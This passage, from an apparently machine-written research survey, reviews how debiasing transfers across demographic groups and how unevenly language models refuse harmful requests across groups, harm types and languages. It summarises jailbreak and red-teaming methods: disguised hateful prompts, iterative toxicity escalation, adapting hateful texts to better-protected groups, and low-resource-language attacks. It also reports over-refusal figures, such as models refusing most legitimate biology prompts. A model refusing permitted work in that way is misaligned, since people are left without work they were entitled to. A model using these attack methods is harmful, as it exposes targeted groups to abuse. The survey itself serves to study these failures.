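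Paraschou and colleagues found a narrower kind of spillover in 2026. They trained three chat models with DPO on BBQ questions about men and women, then tested them on the other dimensions. Overall accuracy rose on every dimension in all three models, by an average of 14.5 points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But all three got worse on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

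| Model | Ambiguous questions, before | Ambiguous questions, after | Clear questions, before | Clear questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 77.8% | 47.3% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6% | 43.3% | 68.0% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.1% | 85.7% | 66.9% | 75.6% |

Llama also lost 5.6 points on ambiguous questions about sexual orientation and 4.0 on those about disability. But it gained 11.6 on those about race, so the training did not make it guess more across all groups. On questions about physical appearance, the models seem to have become more likely to name a person, which raises accuracy when the text supports an answer and lowers it when the text doesn't. A drop in accuracy is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a wrong answer to an ambiguous question can name the person who goes against the stereotype.

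### Method, measure or model

Whether a method fine-tunes a model or edits it later does not fully explain why the results on transfer to other groups conflict. Tong and colleagues found transfer with a correction that leaves the main model's weights unchanged, while Paraschou and colleagues fine-tuned their models and still found some harm. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on text with the group words swapped can work well for some StereoSet categories and generalize poorly to others.

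Differences between models don't explain much either. Chand and colleagues and Paraschou and colleagues both tested 7-billion-parameter chat models from Mistral, in versions 0.3 and 0.2. Size matters to some extent, since the smaller models in Chand and colleagues' study generally lost more language ability.

The choice of measure explains more. ICAT scores fall when a method reduces language ability, whereas the transfer results from GPT-2 use the stereotype score alone. Even two measures of bias can give conflicting results for the same model. When Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B directly to reduce racial bias, its stereotype score improved from 63.9% to 61.4%, but the gap between racial groups in the toxicity of its text grew from 0.03 to 2.75 on their scale.

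The four methods that Chand and colleagues tested also often failed at their main task, lowering the target's stereotype score in only 49% of runs on average. If a method doesn't reduce gender bias, its effect on religious bias is weak evidence of whether a successful reduction would spread. Prompts seem particularly unreliable. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tried several kinds of debiasing prompt and found none that worked consistently across models, tasks and demographic groups.

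Transfer may depend more on what the training rewards than on whether it changes the weights. The strongest transfer came from training on a rule that applies to any group, such as choosing "unknown" when the text gives no evidence. Removing the direction that separates "He is" from "She is" teaches no such rule, so there is less reason to expect it to help with religion. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here compares the two kinds of training on the same models and tests.

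Transfer can also leave large differences in bias between dimensions such as age and physical appearance. *Beyond Model Weights* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in and revise a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA-1.5, fine-tuning cut the average bias score on ambiguous questions from 0.180 to 0.038. Age had a higher score than physical appearance or socioeconomic status both before and after fine-tuning. The scores afterwards were 0.134 for age, 0.045 for physical appearance and 0.019 for socioeconomic status.

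### Whether a remedy should carry over

Even perfect transfer on a benchmark could be the wrong goal. In *Identities are not Interchangeable*, Wang (2025) argues that researchers too often treat race, gender, age and disability as interchangeable, although discrimination takes different forms in each. One benchmark applied stereotypes, such as the idea that women don't belong in science and engineering, to every group on its list. It therefore included the claim that Asians don't belong in those fields, which is close to the opposite of the usual stereotype. A model could learn to reject that claim and get a better score without becoming any fairer to Asians.

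Some harms are also specific to one group. Calling a Black person "articulate" can be a subtle insult, but the word is unlikely to insult a member of another marginalized group. Misgendering particularly harms transgender people, and a test designed around race or religion would miss it.

Wang's example of a chatbot that teaches algebra shows how a remedy could do harm. For gender, the main aim might be to treat every student the same. But word problems that fit students' culture and language can help them learn, so giving everyone identical problems may serve some racial groups worse. A tutor trained to ignore gender would be less useful if it learned to ignore these differences too. Similarly, Raj and colleagues used "deaf" as one of their descriptions, and a model that recommends working with deaf students passes their test even if it would never suggest an interpreter.

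Wang also cites evidence that hate speech detectors made for particular groups do better than general ones. *PersonaHate* found the reverse for all 12 groups it compared, so whether specialized methods do better depends on the task and the data.

The main reply is that some wrongs have the same form for every group. Two loan applications that differ only in the applicants' religion should get the same decision, and so should two that differ only in the applicants' race. It is unfair to guess without evidence which of two people did something wrong, whether the guess relies on age or nationality. Wang accepts that some measures, such as wage gaps, work for any group, and adds that including a neglected group in an existing test can draw attention to that group. The demand is that researchers justify each extension, not that they build a separate method for every group.

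A practical test is whether the right answer would change if the group were different. For ambiguous BBQ questions it wouldn't, so transfer to other groups is desirable. For advice about teaching or workplace accommodation it might, and the model would need examples that show when a difference between people matters.

### How seldom the tests include rare groups

Most of these experiments leave a whole dimension, such as race or religion, out of the fairness training, but the model can already be very familiar with the groups inside it from pretraining text. A good result on religion may mostly reflect how the model treats Muslims, Jews and Christians. StereoSet has only 12 target terms for religion, compared with 149 for race. Raj and colleagues used hundreds of descriptions but report their results by dimension, so the averages could hide poor results for a few groups.

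Small groups are also easy to drop from audits. Wang points to New York City's rules for automated hiring tools, which let auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Estimates for small groups are less reliable, so Wang suggests adding interviews and other qualitative evidence.

Paraschou and colleagues ran the closest test of a less common group. They removed all 864 questions about transgender people from their gender training data and used them only for testing. The table shows the share of each model's original errors that training eliminated, with race for comparison.

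| Model | Men and women | Transgender people | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78% | 50% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | 41% | 41% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74% | 12% | 21% |

All three models improved on questions about transgender people, but by much less than on questions about men and women. Part of that gap probably comes from the test, because the questions about men and women were a random sample from the same set as the training questions, and many BBQ questions are near-copies of each other. Comparing questions about transgender people with questions about race avoids this problem, since the training included neither. Training on gender improved the models' answers about transgender people no more than their answers about race, and in two of the models it improved them less, even though BBQ's gender category includes the questions about transgender people.

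## Audits that change only the group named in a harmful request

To measure how evenly finished models protect different groups, researchers write a harmful request with a blank in place of the target and fill in one group after another. In an example from Khorramrouz and Levy, a model declines to list stereotypes about Mexicans but lists some about French people, a pattern they call selective refusal. Because the prompts differ only in the group's name, any consistent difference in the answers must come from how the model responds to that name.

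The same request can still mean different things when it names different groups. One template asks for a news report that blames a group for the world's conflicts. The request repeats an old conspiracy theory when it names Jews, but is merely odd when it names Taoists. Llama 3.1 70B refused the request about Jews and wrote the report about Taoists. The model may have learned to protect Jews more, or it may have refused because of the conspiracy theory. Swapping the group can't show which explanation is right, or whether a difference came from pretraining, safety training or a deliberate choice by the developer.

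### The same 800 requests for 41 groups

Khorramrouz and Levy made 800 templates out of harmful requests from WildGuardMix, a mostly synthetic dataset. They preferred short requests because longer ones often contain details that fit only one group, so their test covers general insults better than stereotypes about a particular group. They filled each template with one group at a time, using 21 nationalities, 10 religions, 5 genders and 5 sexual orientations, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

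The models refused most of these requests. In a random sample of 500 answers checked by hand, 86% were refusals. Refusal rates still differed between groups, and these differences were similar across models.

| Attribute | Highest refusal rates | Lowest refusal rates |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | Jews, Muslims | Taoists, followed by atheists and Christians |
| Nationality | Mexicans | Americans, Canadians, French people |
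| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Sexual orientation | Different in each model | Heterosexuals |

GPT-4o was an exception on gender, showing no significant differences. Khorramrouz and Levy's chi-square statistic for gender, which grows as the mix of answers differs more between groups, was 867 in Llama, 293 in Gemini with its safety filters off and 11 in GPT-4o. Turning on Gemini's filters roughly doubled the statistic for all four attributes, although the overall mix of refusals and compliance barely changed. The filters may therefore react more strongly to some group names than to others. But each model answered each prompt only once, so some of the change could be chance.

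The rankings are based on refusals, which the automatic scoring labeled more reliably than compliance. Its labels matched human ones with an F1 score of 98% for refusals, but only about 55% for full compliance and for compliance with a disclaimer.

Khorramrouz and Levy also tested 24 combinations of groups on half of the templates. When both groups were highly protected, such as Mexicans and transgender men, the refusal rate for the combination usually fell between the rates for each group alone. American men got the lower of the rates for Americans and men, while American women got the higher of the rates for Americans and women. Adding a transgender identity to a less protected nationality or religion often raised the refusal rate a lot. GPT-4o refused requests about some of these combinations more often than requests about transgender people in general.

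In the small classifier described earlier, every familiar group name adds to the refusal score, so Mexican transgender men should have more protection than either group alone. Their rate instead falls between those of the two groups, which suggests that large models don't simply add up the names. The results for transgender people combined with less protected groups are closer to what the classifier predicts.

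### Disguised attacks on 16 groups

Brito and colleagues put models under more pressure with MiJaBench, which also supplied prompts for their held-out training experiment. It contains 43,961 of these disguised requests, covering 13 groups in English and 9 in Portuguese, with about 2,000 per group in each language. The researchers ran all the prompts on 14 models and had three language models judge each answer by majority vote, which matched human labels 90.5% of the time.

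On average, the models defended against 25% of the English prompts and 24% of the Portuguese ones. The table shows how many percentage points each group's average defense rate was above or below the overall average.

| Group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12 | +5 |
| LGBTQ+ people | +7 | +3 |
| Muslims | +5 | +2 |
| Latinos | +2 | – |
| Mexicans | +2 | – |
| Jews | +1 | +4 |
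| Middle Eastern people | 0 | – |
| Asians | 0 | – |
| Native peoples of the US or Brazil | −2 | −1 |
| Women | −3 | +1 |
| Immigrants | – | −3 |
| Chinese people | −6 | – |
| People with mental disabilities | −8 | – |
| People with physical disabilities | −8 | – |
| Disabled people in general | – | −4 |
| Elderly people | – | −7 |

The gaps between groups were often much larger within a single model. GPT-4o mini had the widest gap, at 42 points, with a defense rate of 54% for attacks naming Black people and 12% for those naming people with mental disabilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash resisted the English attacks best overall, but its rate ranged from 75% for Black people to 38% for people with physical disabilities.

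The ranking was similar in Portuguese, but the gaps were smaller. Black people's advantage over disabled people was 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that safety training in English teaches models the priorities of American public debate, which then apply less strongly in other languages. However, they took the Portuguese claims from a separate collection, so the claims changed along with the language. Some models still had large gaps in Portuguese, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which defended LGBTQ+ people 33 points more often than elderly people.

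MiJaBench has the same number of prompts for each group, but the wording differs. Each group has its own set of hateful claims, some nastier than others, though Brito and colleagues call the attacks on different groups identical. One English claim is that Asians are usually short. Another is that Muslims learn from childhood to hate everyone else, which the dataset counts as an attack on Middle Eastern people.

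Even the paper's example pair of prompts for unequal protection has this problem. Llama 3.3 70B refused the prompt about Mexicans and complied with the one about Chinese people. But the first prompt asks for a policy to restrict where Mexicans may settle, partly on grounds of genetic compatibility, while the second asks for a rule that gives Chinese runners a handicap in an imaginary race. A model that treated both groups the same could easily refuse the first request and grant the second.

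Using 2,000 claims per group evens out chance differences in severity, and Brito and colleagues estimate the remaining sampling error at about plus or minus 2 points. But a large sample doesn't make the comparison fair if claims about Black people are more openly hateful on average than claims about women or disabled people. A better test would use the same claims for several groups where they make sense, or have people rate how harmful each claim is.

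Some of these results also conflict with those from the matched templates. Khorramrouz and Levy found that Llama 3.1 70B refused requests naming Jews and Muslims more often than those naming any other religious group. In MiJaBench, Llama 3.3 70B's defense rate was 3 points above average for Muslims but 8 points below average for Jews. Chinese people had one of the higher refusal rates among nationalities in GPT-4o but a below-average defense rate in GPT-4o mini. Although these models are related rather than identical, the conflicts suggest that a group's rank depends partly on the claims in the test.

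The disguise tactic affected defense rates more than the group did. Average defense rates in English varied by 32 points across the four tactics, from 7% to 39%, and by 20 points across the 13 groups. The scenario made little difference.

### Whether larger models protect groups less evenly

Brito and colleagues argue that larger models protect groups less evenly. They measure unevenness by the standard deviation of a model's defense rates across groups. This standard deviation rose from 0.4 points in the smallest Qwen 3 model to 6.2 points in the largest, while the average defense rate rose from 2% to 16%.

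A floor effect could explain much of this increase. If a model defends against only 3% of attacks on its best-protected group, the gap between any two groups can't exceed 3 points, so a model that protects every group poorly will look fair.

Comparing odds avoids this limit. The odds of a defense are the number of defended prompts divided by the number of successful attacks, so a defense rate of 50% means odds of 1 and 75% means odds of 3. Dividing the odds for the best-protected group by the odds for the worst-protected group gives an odds ratio, which can be large even when both rates are low. The odds ratios below use rounded rates for English.

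| Model | Average defense rate | Best-protected group | Worst-protected group | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 36% | 49% | 27% | 22 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 49% | 24% | 25 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 60% | 31% | 29 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47% | 67% | 33% | 34 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7% | 11% | 3% | 8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14% | 27% | 6% | 21 | 5.8 |
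| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 41% | 11% | 30 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% | 42% | 10% | 32 | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 2% | 3% | 2% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 5% | 10% | 3% | 7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4% | 8% | 2% | 6 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 16% | 31% | 7% | 24 | 6.0 |

The gap in the largest Gemma is four times the gap in the smallest, but the odds ratio rises only from 4.0 to 6.5. Even that rise is uncertain, because the smallest Gemma's odds ratio would be 6.1 if its worst rate were 2% instead of 3%. The ratios for the smaller Qwen models are even rougher. In the Llama family, the average defense rates are high enough that rounding matters little, and the odds ratio still rises from 2.6 to 4.1.

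Comparing models of different sizes with similar average defense rates gives at most weak evidence that size itself makes protection less even. Llama 3B and Llama 1B have about the same defense rate, but the standard deviation across groups is 8.4 points for 3B and 5.9 for 1B. The gap is much smaller between Gemma 27B and 12B, at 9.4 and 8.7 points, and Qwen 8B is slightly more even than Qwen 4B.

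The Portuguese results for Llama are harder to explain by the floor effect. The 1B model had a defense rate of 64% and a gap of 15 points, while the 70B model had a defense rate of 74% and a gap of 33 points. But the four Llama models come from three releases, which may have had different safety training. In the Gemma family, the Portuguese gap shrank from 20 points in the 12B model to 13 in the 27B model, and the average defense rate fell too.

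Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance differed more between model families than between sizes or generations within a family, although they tested few models per family. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical (2026)* reports a pattern closer to the one Brito and colleagues describe, but across languages and in guard models, which screen text for other systems. The most capable guard model was less even across languages in telling hateful text from harmless text than a small one was, scoring 0.33 on the paper's measure of unevenness compared with 0.20.

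The worst-protected group can become better protected even as the gap between groups widens. In all three families, the largest model had a higher defense rate for its worst-protected group than the smallest model had for its own. By Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group measure, the largest models are better, even though most of the improvement went to groups that already had more protection.

### Correcting for the mix of prompts

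Al Hasan and Biswas compared groups using ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 machine-written prompts about 13 groups, half of them hateful and half harmless. Brito and colleagues took their English claims from the same collection, but Al Hasan and Biswas did not add the elaborate disguises that Brito and colleagues used.

The prompts about different groups are again not matched. A larger share of the prompts about some groups is also hateful, which raises those groups' refusal rates even if the model treats every group the same. For example, a model that refuses 50% of hateful prompts and 10% of harmless ones, whichever group they name, will have a higher refusal rate for a group when more of the prompts about it are hateful.

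| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful prompts | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 60 |
| Refusals | 40 + 2 = 42 | 20 + 6 = 26 |
| Raw refusal rate | 42% | 26% |
| Corrected refusal rate | 34% | 34% |

The correction works out what each group's refusal rate would be if all groups had the same mix of prompts:

corrected rate = P(refusal | group, hateful) × P(hateful) + P(refusal | group, harmless) × P(harmless)

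Here P(hateful) and P(harmless) are the shares of hateful and harmless prompts in the whole benchmark. In the example they are 60% and 40%, so both groups get 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 34%. The raw rates were 8 points too high for A and 8 points too low for B.

The real corrections on ToxiGen were much smaller, because its groups have similar mixes. For Llama-3-8B, the raw rate was 1.2 points too high for people with physical disabilities and 1.0 point too low for women. The method doesn't correct for differences in severity.

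Harmful compliance and over-refusal don't need this correction, because each is measured on only one kind of prompt. All but four of the models gave harmful answers to less than 1% of the hateful prompts about each group. The highest rate for any group was 8.99%, from the Indian model Airavata on prompts about people with mental disabilities. Airavata's overall rate was 4.2%.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models generally protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures don't support this. Excluding Airavata, harmful compliance averaged 0.28% for people with physical disabilities, 0.35% for Black people, 0.36% for people with mental disabilities and 0.47% for women. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate for mental disability (0.05%) and its highest for Jews (0.59%).

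For Llama 3.1 8B, the order of two groups even reversed between the audits. With the disguised prompts, it defended less often for people with physical disabilities (32%) than for Black people (56%). With the undisguised hateful prompts, it gave harmful answers more often about Black people (0.15%) than about people with physical disabilities (0.07%). But those harmful answers number only roughly 15 and 5, and when a model defends against almost everything, too few failures remain to reveal much about differences between groups.

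The choice of judge could also matter more than the group. Llama 3.1 8B had an overall harmful compliance rate of 0.11% with one language model as judge and 1.12% with another. Its rates for individual groups, all from the first judge, ranged only from 0.04% to 0.20%.

The differences in over-refusal are larger and depend less on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts about Jews and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% across all groups. Yet it gave harmful answers to 0.19% of the hateful prompts about Jews, almost its highest rate for any group. The extra refusals did not visibly improve protection, which is consistent with the word "Jewish" making the model more cautious without helping it recognize hatred.

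Guard models can have the same problem. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models (2026)* found that three guard models and a simpler content filter flagged mentions of transgender people 1.5 to 1.8 times as often as the comparison text. All three guard models flagged mentions of Western and Northern Europeans unusually rarely. Transgender people also had some of the highest refusal rates in the audit by Khorramrouz and Levy. That audit contained no harmless prompts, so part of what looks like stronger protection could be a reaction to the group's name.

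### Audits with more groups and newer models

Lists of 13 or 41 groups leave out most rare groups. In *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM 2, an older Google model, on 1,266 groups: 1,023 ethnic groups, 193 nationalities and 50 religions. Starting from a mild sentence about a group, they repeatedly asked the model to make the text more toxic until its safety filter blocked the exchange or the text began to repeat. They set the filter to block only content that was very likely to be unsafe.

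| Kind of group | First requests blocked | Average number of toxic rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Religions | 23.8% | 3.5 |
| Nationalities | 10.75% | 5.0 |
| Ethnic groups | 5.41% | 5.2 |

This order fits the idea that rare groups get less protection, since the ethnic groups include many small ones that rarely appear in English text. But the filter may treat religion as more sensitive than nationality or ethnicity. A better test would compare common and rare groups of the same kind, such as large and small ethnic groups. Dutta and colleagues also did not measure how often each group appears in text. Their results concern a filter more than safety training, and Google strengthened its protections after the study.

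As PaLM 2's attacks on obscure groups became more toxic, the model often added women, immigrants, LGBTQ+ people and other common targets, some of which were not on the starting list. Weak protection for a little-known group can therefore expose better-known groups to abuse too.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested five somewhat newer models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4) in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They used 80 templates that ask for a joke told by a member of one group about another, covering 33 identities. Some requests were friendly and others malicious. The table shows how many points more often each model refused jokes in the direction listed than with the two groups swapped.

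| Joke by → about | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy → poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied → physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| White → Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Straight → gay | 45.0 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Male → female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Software engineer → janitor | 33.8 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 35.0 | 2.5 |

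Kim and colleagues describe the pattern as a rule against "punching down", or mocking people with less power. Physically disabled people were well protected in this test but poorly protected in MiJaBench, which is another reason to doubt that models have one fixed ranking of groups. Reversing a joke changes both who tells it and whom it mocks, so part of the difference between the two directions comes from the speaker. Claude was 20 points more likely to refuse a joke about bisexual people when the request named a straight speaker than when it named no speaker. Grok 4 treated the two directions much more alike, except on race, so a capable model need not have large gaps.

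The ranking of groups by refusal rate is different again in image models. *VISTA (2026)* measured how often six models refused to describe people in pictures. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people, while four other models rarely refused for anyone. *Physiognomy Revisited (2026)* tested GPT and Gemini models on requests to edit pictures of people. The models refused requests involving Asian and Hispanic identities more often than those involving Black or white ones, and requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight". Refusing to describe or edit a picture is different from refusing to write hateful text, so these results mainly show that refusals are also uneven in other kinds of system.

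### Frequency, public attention or deliberate choice

Brito and colleagues conclude that models memorize protections for groups prominent in their safety data. Al Hasan and Biswas also suspect gaps in that data. But neither of these teams, nor Khorramrouz and Levy, counted how often the groups appear in the safety data of the models they tested.

Rarity in ordinary text explains the results poorly, as the case of Christians showed earlier. Americans and men are also common in English text, but requests naming them had some of the lowest refusal rates. Bahá'ís are much rarer, yet they were generally not among the three religious groups with the lowest rates. Llama 3.1 70B refused requests naming Ethiopians and Congolese people at some of the highest rates for any nationality, well above its rates for Canadians and French people.

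How often each group appears in safety data could still explain many of these cases, because a group can be common in text but rarely appear as the target of a harmful request. People who write safety examples probably think of attacks on Jews or Muslims sooner than attacks on Christians. But public attention would lead to the same pattern, because it influences which attacks people write down, which ones annotators mark as harmful and how ordinary text discusses prejudice. An audit of finished models can't show which of these influences caused the pattern.

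The frequency explanation fits women less well. Researchers who build hate speech datasets often include gender as a target, and the safety examples for Olmo 3 mention gender slightly more often than race. Yet women had below-average protection in the English part of MiJaBench, and Khorramrouz and Levy found much lower refusal rates for women than for transgender people in two of the three models they tested. Public attention may explain this better if people treat sexist remarks as less serious than racist or transphobic ones, but none of the audits tested that. The claims about women in MiJaBench may also have been milder.

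A model that has learned to refuse attacks on Black people could also refuse attacks on Ethiopians and Congolese people, even if its safety data hardly mentions them. Safety data probably contains few attacks on janitors too, yet four of the five models refused a software engineer's jokes about janitors far more often than a janitor's jokes about software engineers. Those models may have learned a broader rule against mocking people with less power, one that doesn't protect majority groups.

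Some people would defend that exception. A hateful article about Muslims can add to discrimination that Muslims already face, while a similar article about Americans is less likely to endanger their jobs or safety. On this view, equal refusal rates would not reflect real differences in harm, and developers could sensibly choose a lower rate for majority groups. The results from Kim and colleagues fit such a policy but don't show that anyone chose it.

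Other definitions of hate speech also cover abuse of majorities. The one in *Same Sentence, Different Construct (2026)* covers abuse of anyone for their religion, sex, national origin or several other characteristics, so abuse of Christians for being Christian would count. The defence also fails for Taoists, who are a small minority in most English-speaking countries, and it doesn't justify protecting elderly or disabled people less than other vulnerable groups.

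Leaving majority groups less protected can also endanger other groups. Khorramrouz and Levy took harmful texts that Llama 3.1 70B had written about less protected groups and asked it to adapt them to groups it had refused to attack. Human annotators judged that it succeeded about 89% of the time. They sometimes disagreed because a new version had lost much of its harm, as when a joke mocking heterosexuals became a gentle one about an asexual person. Khorramrouz and Levy tested only one model, but their result shows how a developer who permitted attacks on majorities could also weaken the protection of minorities.

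## Uneven protection across harm categories, languages and little-known people

Auditors don't know how often each named group appears in the safety data, so their audits can't show whether frequency causes uneven protection. Researchers can also test this by comparing kinds of harm and languages. They have compared far more models on kinds of harm than on groups, and they can estimate how much text exists in each language.

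### Gaps between kinds of harm

Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models and sorted the results into 215 categories. For each test, they measure how uneven a model is by subtracting its score in its worst category from its score in its best. The average gap is 16.8 points in the tests of whether models avoid harmful content, and 41.1 points in the tests of over-refusal. Over-refusal therefore seems to depend on the topic even more than safety does. A model's overall score can hide such gaps. Grok 3 mini averages 94% on the harmful-content tests, but in one of them it scores above 90% in two categories and below 70% in the other three.

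Deniz and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples without the principle behind them. That is close to the separate-refusals hypothesis, but the gaps between categories are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because many categories have few prompts and chance accounts for part of every gap. On one of the harmful-content tests, which has about 40 prompts in each of 14 categories, a model with a 97% chance of a safe answer in every category would still show an average gap of about 8 points between its best and worst categories. On XSTest, which has 18 categories of 25 prompts, a model that was right 90% of the time in every category would show a gap of about 21 points. The differences between categories are probably real, but smaller than the averages suggest.

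Tests with equal numbers of prompts per topic make it easier to see which topics models refuse. Xie and colleagues gave 56 models ten requests on each of 44 topics. The models refused requests about harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes most often, complying with 9% to 11% of them on average. But most models readily gave legal advice.

How often each topic appeared in training doesn't explain this contrast well, because child sexual abuse and unqualified professional advice were both rare in the preference data that Kumar and colleagues sorted. The 56 models were also trained on other data, but it would be surprising if child abuse were common in that data and legal advice rare.

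More recent models show a similar pattern. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade et al., 2026) tested 14 models on 335 narrow risks taken from government regulations and company policies. A refusal scores 1, an evasive or partial answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00, but only because their developers' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The table shows five of the models that did receive the prompts.

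| Kind of request | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sowing division | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fraud | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Misinformation | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Advice in regulated fields | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
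| Automated decisions about people | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| **All requests** | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

Each narrow risk has only eight prompts, two in each of four languages, so the scores for small categories are rough. But all five models scored at least about half a point lower on automated decisions than on hate speech.

Broad categories can also hide differences within them. In *AIR-Bench 2024*, an earlier version of the same test, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that 22 models refused hate speech more consistently than anything else. The models refused most requests for hatred based on age, but many often complied when it was based on gender, occupation or genetic information. In Brito and colleagues' Portuguese prompts, by contrast, elderly people were the worst-protected group. Within self-harm, models were also less likely to refuse requests about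 cutting than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

### When a low score reflects a disagreement

The lowest scores come from requests that many people would not want a model to refuse. Zeng and colleagues describe a prompt that gives a bank's assistant a customer's credit score, income and debts and asks it to decide on a $50,000 loan. Regulators consider such automated decisions risky, but a developer could reasonably consider the request ordinary office work. If so, the model complies because nobody trained it to refuse, and training it on more examples of other harms would not change that.

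Refusals can fall because a company chooses to relax its policy. Xie and colleagues found that earlier GPT models refused most requests for advice on adult topics, while GPT-4o answered most of them. GPT-4o still refused every request for sexually explicit writing. Both results match the rules OpenAI published in May 2024, which allow discussion of adult topics but not erotica. A test that counts every answer as a failure would record the drop in refusals as a loss of safety.

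Policy is a less certain explanation in another case. OpenAI removed military uses from its policy's list of risks, and Zeng and colleagues found that later versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused fewer than 10% of military requests. But the average refusal rate across the risks that the policies did mention also fell, from above 60% in the older versions to below 40% in the newest, so the drop in military refusals may have been part of a general loosening.

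Models differ widely in how often they refuse biology research requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave models biology research prompts at several levels of risk. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 90.9% of all the prompts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite refused 1.1%. Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate requests, compared with about a third for the two previous Opus versions. Such large differences between companies, and between versions from one company, seem to reflect different decisions about acceptable risk more than different amounts of training data.

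It is fairer to judge a model by its developer's own policy. Anthropic's policy covered advice in regulated industries, yet Zeng and colleagues found that its Claude 3 models refused fewer than 20% of such requests. The models' average refusal rate was above 90% for most of the other risks in the policy. The low rate could mean that training left a gap or that Anthropic wanted careful answers instead of refusals, and refusal rates alone can't distinguish the two.

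Some failures are hard to explain as disagreements between developers. *CAREBench* (2026) tested seven models on child safety, where developers presumably share the same broad aim. The share of unacceptable answers ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58.0% for GPT-5.4, and three other models failed on more than 30% of the prompts. Models reliably refuse blunt requests about crimes against children, so these results suggest that protection against the obvious form of a harm may not extend to less obvious ones.

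The results for weapons are harder to interpret. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 declined only 50% of requests about indiscriminate weapons, but 100% in several of the most severe categories. The same model refused 75% of the biology prompts in *RefusalBench*, so it did not lack caution about dangerous science in general. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used roughly 200 prompts across 14 categories, so the 50% figure is probably based on only a few answers, and differences in wording could explain it.

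### Languages with little text

Comparing languages comes closer to a graded test of rarity. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) uses a common definition of a low-resource language as one that makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. By its figures, Afrikaans and Swahili each make up 0.0095% and isiXhosa makes up 0.0007%.

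These are shares of raw text, which can indicate how much pretraining material a language has but not how many safety examples. The two are probably correlated, so comparing languages can't easily separate their effects. A request's language is also distinct from its target. A model could refuse English requests for attacks on Hausa people and still fail to protect people who write in Hausa.

In work first published in 2023, Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that this happened even when users had no bad intent. It also cites a later benchmark in which models produced more toxic text in languages with fewer resources.

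Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and concluded that the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages persists. They attribute it partly to uneven pretraining text and partly to a shortage of preference data written originally in those languages. Either cause would weaken protection in languages with less data, but the remedies differ. A model that can't read a language needs more text in it, while one that reads it well and still complies with harmful requests needs better safety training.

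### Weak language ability and weak safety

Poor language ability can make a model look safe, because a harmful answer requires the model to understand the request and write something useful. Xie and colleagues translated their 440 requests into five languages. The table gives each model's compliance rate in English and the percentage-point change after translation.

| Model | English | French | Chinese | Marathi | Tamil | Malayalam |
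|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | +2 | +2 | 0 | +1 | −4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16% | +5 | +7 | +20 | +22 | +21 |
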